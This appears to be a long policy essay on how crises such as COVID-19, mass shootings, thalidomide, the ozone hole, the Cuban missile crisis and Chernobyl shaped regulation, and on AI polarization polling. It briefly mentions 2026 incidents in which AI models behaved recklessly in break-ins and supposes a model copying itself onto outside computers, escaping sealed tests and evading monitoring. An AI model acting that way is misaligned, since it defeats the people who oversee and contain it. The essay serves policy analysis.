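The WHO declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on January 30, 2020, but many governments did little for the next month. The British inquiry concluded in 2025 that if the country had locked down a week earlier in March 2020, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England during the first wave. It also found that officials had delayed restrictions partly because they feared people would soon tire of them, an idea with no basis in behavioral science. People did eventually tire of restrictions, but acting on that fear was a harmful mistake.

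WHO estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. Scientists developed effective vaccines in less than a year, partly because governments had funded research on related viruses and vaccine technology long before the emergency. Those vaccines saved millions of lives. The response failed more often where officials could not correct a mistake or agree when to end a measure.

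Surface cleaning is the clearest example. Early in 2020, nobody knew how much the virus spread through touch, so disinfecting door handles was sensible. By that summer, scientists had good evidence that people mostly caught it from the air. New York still closed its subway every night until May 2021, officially to disinfect the trains, after the CDC had put the risk of infection from touching a contaminated surface below 1 in 10,000. Unlike cleaner air, the cleaning was visible to passengers. It did little direct harm, but some of the money and effort could have gone toward better ventilation.

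In March 2020, WHO posted that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne", and it did not clearly correct this for more than a year. The post made it harder for WHO to change its advice. If WHO had said that airborne spread was possible but not proven, it could have changed its advice without seeming to contradict itself.

### Punishing the country that reports

In November 2021, South African scientists announced that they had found a new COVID-19 variant, later named Omicron. Within days, the United States, Britain and the European Union restricted travel from southern Africa. Omicron was already in Europe by then, and Dutch officials later found it in samples taken before the announcement. The South African government said the world was punishing it for having good scientists, and one of those scientists warned that canceled flights could leave laboratories without the chemicals they needed to study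 the virus.

Travel bans can work. New Zealand closed its borders early and kept the virus out for long periods, until most people could be vaccinated. One study estimated that closing Wuhan in January 2020 delayed the epidemic elsewhere in China by only three to five days, but at first cut the number of infected travelers leaving the country by nearly 80%. A ban on travel from a few African countries could do much less once the variant was spreading elsewhere.

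Such bans may also discourage the next report. A government that expects to lose tourists and trade will be tempted to wait to report until it is certain, because it bears the loss while other countries get most of the benefit. There is little evidence that countries hid later variants for this reason, and South African researchers kept publishing. Fineberg's committee had already pointed out that a country could impose stricter travel limits than WHO advised, refuse to explain why, and face no penalty. AI companies that search their own records for break-ins have a similar problem if disclosing what they find mainly leads to subpoenas.

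### Fewer powers and less money

The Washington Post reported in 2023 that at least 30 American states had passed laws since 2020 limiting the powers of public health officials. Nearly all of these states had Republican legislatures, and people's behavior and death rates also differed by party.

Some of these laws restored ordinary democratic control. Ohio's legislature gave itself the power to cancel health orders, which is a reasonable check on officials who might otherwise extend an emergency indefinitely. Officials can still act quickly, but they have to justify their orders later. North Dakota went further and barred state officials from requiring masks at all, even if the next virus is ten times as deadly. Such bans are probably counterproductive, because they could leave a state less able to deal with a severe pandemic than it was before COVID-19.

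The US government also left some pandemic preparations unfunded and cut money for others. In 2021, President Biden's advisers proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and other preparations. Congress never approved the plan. In 2025, the Trump administration moved to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health departments, and ended nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that was ready first in 2020. Some of the grants funded COVID-19 work that was no longer urgent, but health departments also used them to track other diseases.

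Fear of AI has since revived some of this work. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes how officials' worry that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack led the administration to rebuild biosecurity efforts it had earlier cut. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* called for restoring White House biodefense staff and updating national strategies. The work had lapsed even though a pandemic had killed over a million Americans, and the danger that revived it is still hypothetical.

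### An unfinished treaty

Governments adopted a pandemic agreement on May 20, 2025, which WHO describes as legally binding. It cannot take effect until countries finish an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the products that companies develop from them. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of vaccines in return for sending samples quickly, while richer countries worry about burdening vaccine makers.

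Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged governments to complete the negotiations. The negotiators met again in September but still disagreed about which viruses the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. Some delegates saw no reason to rush, but one of the agreement's original architects disagreed, as Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat, rejoined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize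 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Even then, national legislatures will have to ratify the agreement, and the United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, has left WHO. The main international treaty prompted by COVID-19 may still protect nobody seven years after the disease appeared. The delay has not made the world less safe than it would have been without a treaty, unless governments put off other preparations while waiting for it.

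### The dispute over virus research

In 2025, a WHO expert group concluded that most of the available evidence suggested COVID-19 had spread to people from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not shared. The possibility of an accident drew attention to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other microbe new abilities. Some of these experiments make a microbe spread more easily so that scientists can learn which natural changes to watch for. Critics think this knowledge is rarely worth the risk of an escape.

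American policy has changed several times. The government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and resumed it in 2017 under a special review, which covered only a handful of projects. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new pause and a stricter policy, which the White House published in July 2026. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* covers the change. The most important parts, as the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报, 2026) describes them, are:

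- The government will not fund seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. The ban also covers re-creating extinct viruses and making "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules.
- An independent board, and no longer the agency that pays for the work, will review projects that might fall under the ban.
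- Scientists who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new grants in the life sciences for up to five years.
- Researchers in China and some other countries can no longer receive federal money.

The independent board fixes a weakness, because an agency that wants a project to succeed is a poor judge of its dangers. But the policy does not cover privately funded research, which Congress would have to regulate. Marc Lipsitch of Stanford University, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the new ones could turn out to be too loose or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that other supporters of regulation also worried about the vague wording. About half of the 40 projects that officials had paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Experts told Martonicz (2026), in *Can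 We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared.

The ban could make a pandemic less likely by stopping a dangerous experiment, or make one more harmful by discouraging work on treatments. Its effect depends mostly on how the board interprets the seven categories. Where COVID-19 came from does not change the effect, because an experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic carries the same risk whether the last pandemic began in a laboratory or a market.

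### What carries over to AI

The same reasoning applies when nobody can find the root cause of an AI incident. After the break-ins of 2026, developers could seal their test environments without knowing why the models had behaved recklessly. But they would need to know more about the cause before claiming a newly trained model was safe.

Alexander's question is also useful for AI. Suppose a government worries that a model could copy itself onto outside computers. It could prepare an emergency shutdown now, with legal authority, trained staff and a way to find the copies, and use it only if a model escaped from a sealed test. It could also say in advance what evidence would let the developer resume work. These preparations would make it easier both to order a shutdown and to end one. But Sencer's objection is stronger here than it was in 1976. Software can spread in seconds, while a virus needs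 days to cross a country, so a shutdown triggered by the first escape might come too late. For the most dangerous models, the trigger would have to be something testers can measure before an escape, such as the ability to evade monitoring.

WHO's experience in 2009 suggests that governments should publish the names and financial interests of their AI advisers when they appoint them. This matters more for AI than for flu because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them.

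Health officials had some advantages that do not exist for AI. Influenza has caused pandemics for centuries, yet experts in 1976 read too much into three of them and expected a new one about every eleven years. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have no past cases to count. The 1976 program could reach 40 million people because every state already had a health department, with nurses and doctors who knew how to run a vaccination campaign. AI safety has few researchers and no comparable local offices. Ford could also cancel the swine flu program without worrying that a rival would gain an advantage by continuing it.

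Successful prevention may also be harder to recognize with AI than in a pandemic. New Zealanders could see that closing their border had saved lives by comparing their country with others that had let the virus in. If governments prevented an AI catastrophe that would have affected everyone, there would be no unprotected country to compare with. Voters would see the delays and expense of the precautions, and officials would have to defend them with evidence from smaller incidents and tests.

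## Does a crisis turn AI risk into a party issue?

Officials who cite smaller incidents to defend AI precautions need voters of both parties to accept that evidence, but those voters may not. Even an event that endangers everyone can lead to polarization, a widening gap between the views of rival parties and their supporters.

### How a shared danger divides people

Few voters have time to study AI policy, so many of them follow politicians they already trust. In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave liberal and conservative students a welfare plan and told them which party supported it. Liberals backed even a harsh plan if they thought Democrats supported it, and conservatives backed a generous one if they thought Republicans did. Both groups believed they had judged the plan on its merits. After an AI incident, millions of people could form their opinions from a party leader's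 first statement, before investigators have finished their work.

People also tend to blame the opposing party. Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked Americans which officials were to blame for the deaths and damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. When participants saw each official's party, they put more of the blame on the opposing party. They judged more fairly when they also saw each official's job. This remedy may not work well for AI, because it is often unclear which American official is responsible for AI.

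Some people doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this in four studies. In one, participants read a forecast that the Earth would warm by 3.2°F this century, along with a possible remedy. Among Republicans, 55% accepted the forecast when the remedy was green technology from private companies, compared with 22% when it was government regulation. Democrats' answers hardly changed. The effect also appeared among supporters of gun control, who played down the number of violent break-ins after reading that looser gun laws would help prevent them. Campbell told Duke University (2014) that the cure "can be more immediately threatening than the problem." The samples were fairly small, and some participants may have been rejecting the policy rather than the forecast.

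Democrats and Republicans already disagree about how to handle AI. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,002 registered voters in which six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. If voters hear about loss of control mainly from people who want a global treaty, many Republicans may doubt the danger itself. Many Democrats might doubt it too if they heard about it mainly from generals who wanted more power.

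### What a party dispute costs

When a policy is associated with one party, the other may cancel it after the next election. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, including its reporting rules for developers. A company that expects the next president to abolish a rule has little reason to spend heavily on meeting it, so the rule may achieve little even while it is in force.

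Disputes over facts do more lasting damage. In a 2020 research agenda on AI and human survival, Andrew Critch and David Krueger listed impaired public discussion of the danger as one of four social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely. They worried that the subject could become politicized, as climate change had. Congress would struggle to pass even a narrow law on sealed test environments if half its members thought reports of an escaped model were a trick by the other party.

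But an issue can also stall when neither party cares about it. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought in early summer that AI would probably make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A party that campaigned on AI safety and won could pass a law that two indifferent parties would not have passed. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 passed without any Republican votes and has survived every attempt to repeal it. Polarization is therefore counterproductive only if it blocks or undoes more protection than party competition creates.

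### Mass shootings and gun laws

Mass shootings are a good test because they shock people of both parties and happen often enough for researchers to count what follows. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin collected more than 20,000 gun bills introduced by state legislators in the 25 years ending in 2014, and about 3,200 that became law. They compared states in the year after a mass shooting with other states in the same year, allowing for lasting differences between states.

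A mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills in the affected state over the following year, and the increase was larger when the shooting got more news coverage. Mass shootings account for well under 1% of American gun deaths, but each death in a mass shooting led to dozens of times as many bills as an ordinary gun homicide.

The laws that passed depended on which party controlled the legislature. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled. Democratic legislatures did not pass significantly more gun laws of any kind, and the researchers found no significant overall increase in laws tightening restrictions.

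Republican legislators responded to the shootings by making it easier to carry a gun, since many of them believe that an armed teacher or bystander can stop a killer. RAND's reviews of the research have found evidence that some laws loosening gun restrictions, such as those that let people use deadly force without first trying to retreat, increase homicides. To that extent, the response was counterproductive. Similarly, if an American AI model escaped, a legislature whose main fear was falling behind China might remove rules that it thought were slowing American companies down.

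After a crisis, politicians sometimes vote against their party's usual position. In 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a gun to 21 and let courts take guns from dangerous people. In 2022, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, 15 Republican senators helped pass a modest federal gun law. But new restrictions also provoke resistance. UCLA Anderson Review cites a count of more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states that had passed resolutions opposing enforcement of such laws.

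### COVID-19 in two countries

Americans split along party lines over COVID-19 within weeks. Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues used location data from about 15 million smartphones a day to measure how much people reduced their movements between March and May 2020. Counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 distanced 14% less than those that had voted for Clinton. The vote predicted distancing better than population density, income or the number of local cases did. The gap grew over time, although the researchers had expected it to shrink as the danger became clearer. Infections and deaths later rose faster in the counties that had distanced less.

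The vaccination gap between Trump and Biden counties also widened over time. KFF, a health research organization, found a difference of about two percentage points in April 2021. By mid-September, 53% of people in Biden counties were fully vaccinated, compared with 40% in Trump counties.

Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz matched voter registrations with 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio to see whether death rates also differed by party. They estimated excess deaths, those beyond what earlier years would predict for people of the same age, county and party. Before all adults could get a Covid vaccine, Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates. From May to December 2021, the rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and the gap was larger in counties with lower vaccination rates. The researchers did not know who had been vaccinated,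 and two states cannot represent the whole country. But the timing strongly suggests that the difference in vaccination caused much of the difference in deaths.

A leader who helps start a political division may be unable to end it. Trump's government had paid to develop the Covid vaccines, and he later recommended them, but some of his own supporters booed him for it at a rally in Alabama in August 2021.

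In Canada, COVID-19 did not divide the parties at first. Eric Merkley and colleagues studied politicians' social media posts, internet searches and surveys in the spring of 2020. They found no member of Parliament from any party who played down the pandemic, and Canadians' views of its seriousness did not depend on which party they supported. This agreement among politicians helped during the most dangerous months, before there was a vaccine. The parties divided later. When truck drivers blocked the center of Ottawa in early 2022 to protest vaccine rules, some Conservative politicians supported them.

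### What Americans think about AI

In 2025, Americans of both parties were about equally worried about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) describes a survey of 5,023 adults that June by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. The survey asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned. The Republican figure had fallen from 59% in 2023, while the Democratic figure had risen from 31% in 2021, so the similarity may have been temporary.

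Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults the same question in June 2026, after the Mythos announcement but before the Hugging Face intrusion. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, up two points from a year earlier.

Party differences are larger on questions about policy or how serious the danger is. In 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,330 adult citizens on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI.

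Other pollsters asked similar questions after the summer's incidents. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives the share who called AI's risks very serious in a September 18–21 poll. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults on September 24–28 about the speed of AI development. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, covers October.

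| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
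| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 |

These polls do not show that the incidents divided the public. Their questions differed, and the largest gap between the parties before the incidents was as wide as any afterward. In the autumn, majorities of both parties wanted more regulation.

The best evidence of a change comes from a question about extinction. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and about 46% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of concerned liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of concerned conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

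That is polarization by ideology, which is not quite the same as polarization by party. Its cause is harder to identify, because those three years included not only the break-ins but also Trump's return to office, his alliance with several technology executives and a growing fight over data centers. The September poll also came soon after Trump attacked people who warned about AI, which may have influenced answers on both sides.

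Broad questions can hide such a difference. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats saw AI as a risk to society. But those figures combine everyone who chose "somewhat", "mostly" or "very", so they don't show whether one party was more worried than the other. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute favors regulation, and it asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to increase agreement. Even so, the five-point gap suggests that some safety measures are not yet partisan.

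### When politicians' names come up

Americans' trust in government regulation of AI depends partly on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024, under Biden, to 74% in February 2026, under Trump. Among Republicans, the share fell from 70% to 61% over the same period. Some Democrats may therefore distrust a sensible safety program, such as the one Trump's Super Intelligence Force is planning, because his officials run it.

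The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether Kamala Harris, whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have regulated AI better than he had. Among Democrats, 73% said she would have, compared with 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight policy areas in the survey, but it was far larger than the 24-point gap on whether the government had done too little. When the question named two familiar politicians, people split along party lines much as they do on other issues.

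Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September poll by The New York Times and Siena in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant lead. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better.

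### Divisions inside the parties

Politicians are divided too, but mostly within their own parties. Many Republicans want a single, light national standard for AI companies, while others distrust those companies or want states to be free to regulate them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from Trump's main budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State. Trump tried to restrict state AI laws by executive order that December, but some Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, continued to defend them.

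Democrats disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Bernie Sanders, who votes with them, wants a pause. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025. Rothschild says Democrats talk about the urgency of AI but have no common plan.

These divisions allow members of both parties to sponsor bills together, as they did with the FRONTIER Act. In 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. But shared sponsorship is weak evidence of agreement, because legislators can sponsor a bill they never expect to vote on. The 99–1 vote is stronger evidence, although senators had different reasons for their votes, and some mainly wanted to protect states' rights or children.

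### Money in the midterms

The largest AI campaign groups tried to win influence in both parties. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It set up separate groups to support Republicans and Democrats. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and is led by two former members of Congress, one from each party, did the same. Anthropic, which critics accuse of wanting rules that suit it, gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy group in February 2026.

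Leading the Future's first public target was Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. A group connected with Public First supported him, so two networks with money from leaders or owners of rival AI companies fought over a Democratic primary. Leading the Future's ads criticized Bores for working at Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration authorities, rather than for his AI law.

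Spending like this may keep AI from dividing the parties, because each network needs allies in both. It could still discourage useful laws by frightening legislators. It could eventually divide the parties too, if candidates who favor regulation win mostly Democratic primaries and candidates who oppose it win mostly Republican ones.

### Trump and the guardrails

Republicans could learn more about their party's position on AI from Trump's statements than from any campaign ad, and those statements changed during the autumn. On September 14, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) that he had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity. His position did not seem popular. In the AP-NORC poll later that month, 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI and 67% disapproved. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, described in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take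 AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters wanted new regulations.

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

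The president had stopped dismissing the danger entirely but had not accepted strong rules. A Republican official who calls for testing models therefore no longer has to contradict him about whether there is a danger to test for. Republican voters may now become more worried about AI, or they may disregard his new position as they did his advice on vaccines. Democrats might also turn against guardrails that they associate with him.

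Trump's position and his voters' views agree most closely on China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead. A verified agreement that slowed both the United States and China would avoid this choice, so it might divide the parties less than a pause by the United States alone.

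### AI politics in other countries

Elsewhere, AI laws have passed with broad support. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. That December, South Korea's National Assembly passed its main AI law with 260 of the 264 members present voting for it, less than two weeks after impeaching the country's president. South Korean politics was bitterly divided at the time, but the parties did not fight over AI. By the end of 2025, more than 100 members of Britain's two houses of Parliament, from several parties, had supported a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

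All of this predates the incidents of 2026, so it does not show that the agreement would survive a crisis. These laws also contain many measures that businesses could accept, and a proposal to halt AI development would be a harder test. American campaigners also cannot simply point to Europe as a model. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, but only 33% of Republicans did.

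### How far has it gone?

Americans have started to polarize over AI, but mainly in how strongly they feel. Liberals have become much more afraid of extinction while conservatives have not, and Democrats are more likely to call the risks very serious. Supporters of both parties still agree on keeping AI under human control, and most want more regulation. Politicians' support for safety rules does not yet follow party lines. There is no good evidence that the incidents caused the growing gap.

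The break-ins also gave the parties little to fight over. They killed nobody, private companies were clearly responsible, and no governor or president had to close schools or ban travel. Americans were only beginning to pay attention to AI. Navigator Research found that the share who placed it among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026 and 21% in October. A deadly accident shortly before an election, with an unpopular official to blame and a costly remedy that only one party supported, could divide Americans much faster.

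## When has alarm led to a response that reduced the danger?

Political parties sometimes agree on how to respond to a frightening event. In 1962, Congress unanimously passed a strict drug law after news that a sedative had injured thousands of babies abroad. That law and three other responses to alarm probably made people safer, although an arms build-up followed one of them.

| Alarm | Agreed cause | Was a remedy ready? | Who paid? | Did rivals share an interest? |
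|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | A drug taken early in pregnancy | Yes, a bill in Congress | Drug companies, and patients who waited longer for new drugs | Mostly, since every company faced the same rules |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Suspected but unproven when countries signed a treaty | Partly, since substitutes were possible but expensive | Chemical companies, their customers and rich governments | Yes |
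| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Disputed, but both sides blamed slow messages for adding to the danger | Yes, test-ban talks had begun in 1958 | Both governments, very little | In avoiding war, but not in who was stronger |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The operators at first, later also the reactor's design | Yes, voluntary guidelines | Governments, very little | Yes, since fallout crosses borders |

### Thalidomide

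In 1957, the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as an unusually safe sedative. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies worldwide had missing or shortened limbs or other injuries, and many died. In late 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia separately identified the drug as the cause, and the company withdrew it.

A law passed after an earlier drug disaster helped protect Americans from thalidomide. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* describes how 71 adults and 34 children died after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, at a time when companies could sell a new drug without approval. The 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but let them start selling if the agency did not object in time. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who received the thalidomide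 application in 1960, repeatedly found it incomplete, and each time the period for objecting began again. The FDA eventually counted 17 children in the United States injured by thalidomide, some of whose mothers had received the pills from doctors testing them for the manufacturer.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, but by June 1962 other senators had weakened his bill. In July, the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the US market. Congress then strengthened the bill and passed it by October. The new law required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug and to prove in controlled trials that it worked.

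The law's requirement that companies prove effectiveness would not by itself have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug was an effective sedative. But the controlled trials used to prove effectiveness also reveal side effects. The FDA also later removed more than 1,000 older products that did not work as claimed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cost patients more than it saved them, because companies introduced less than half as many new drugs. Other researchers replied that the decline had started before 1962 and also affected other countries.

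West Germany had far more thalidomide victims than the United States but did not require full proof that drugs were safe and effective until a 1976 law. The United States already had an agency, a bill and a senator who had spent years on the subject. Two countries are weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that preparation can matter more than the number of victims.

### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed serious damage. In May 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

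Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The measurements that convinced most scientists that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole came slightly later. Governments could act before the cause was certain because they had designed the treaty to let them tighten its limits. By 1992, they had agreed that rich countries would stop nearly all CFC production by 1996.

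DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had long resisted regulation but supported international limits from 1986. It could develop substitutes, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. Rich countries created a fund in 1990 to help poorer ones switch, and members of the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it. The United States and the Soviet Union joined, which gave the treaty the great-power agreement that Sears considered decisive.

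The ozone layer is now recovering. Some substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too. In 2018, scientists discovered from air samples that someone was making a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down.

Countries that want to limit AI would find this success harder to copy. A secret AI project might give its owner military dominance and be much harder to detect than a secret CFC factory, which makes a small profit and leaves traces in the air.

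### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. After nearly two weeks, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Some of the leaders' messages took many hours to arrive, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled that a telegraph company sent a messenger on a bicycle to collect his cables.

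In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. In August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Five years of talks and public fear of fallout had laid the groundwork, and the crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to finish the treaty. The three governments left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and they continued those tests for decades. During the 1967 Middle East war, President Johnson used the hotline to explain American aircraft movements that Soviet leaders might have taken for an attack.

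The crisis also humiliated the Soviet Union. A senior Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. It had planned some of this build-up before the crisis, so the humiliation explains only part of it.

Larger arsenals made a possible war more destructive, but protected missiles that could survive a first strike may also have made such a strike less tempting. So it is hard to say whether the responses to the crisis reduced the danger overall, although the hotline almost certainly did. An AI incident could likewise lead two governments to set up an emergency channel while spending more on the AI race.

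### Chernobyl

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government told neighboring countries nothing for two days, and admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. By September 26, governments had adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires countries to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across a border, and the other makes it easier to request and send help.

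After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, negotiators were able to draft conventions on accident notification and emergency assistance quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects. They also did not need to settle why the reactor had exploded. Soviet experts mainly blamed the operators that summer, and the agency's advisers put more weight on design flaws in 1992. The conventions required little of governments, and every government wanted to be told about fallout before its own detectors picked it up.

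But notification does not make a reactor safer, and the conventions do not punish a country that stays silent. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists concluded that it had probably come from the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident. Changes to the fuel and control rods of similar Soviet reactors probably did more than the conventions to prevent another Chernobyl. Nuclear companies also founded a worldwide association in 1989 to inspect one another's plants, much as American companies had done after Three Mile Island.

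### How often does alarm help?

These four cases are well known partly because something useful followed, and the invasion of Iraq partly because so much went wrong. Historians write less about crises that change little. Suppose that 100 crises lead to 20 harmful responses, 20 useful ones and 60 that make no difference. If historians write about ten of the harmful responses, five of the useful ones and three of the rest, their readers will think that 56% of responses do harm, when the true figure is 20%.

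The academic volume *Policy Shock* compares how the United States, Japan and European countries changed their regulations after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. In its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they studied crises that were typically followed by some change, because they wanted to know how regulation changes after a crisis. Their cases therefore cannot show how often it changes. They suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy led to no significant new regulation, and that Congress created its 1990 program against acid rain without any crisis.

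*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), a presentation of the project, lists conditions that separate significant changes from cosmetic ones. They include severe harm, clear victims and villains, and a public that feels the same thing could happen to it. Repeated crises also help, because they add pressure and give officials time to improve their ideas. It helps, too, if the government had invested in a reform before opponents blocked it, as with Kefauver's bill. The process often takes a decade or more, so it is too early to judge the response to the AI incidents of 2026.

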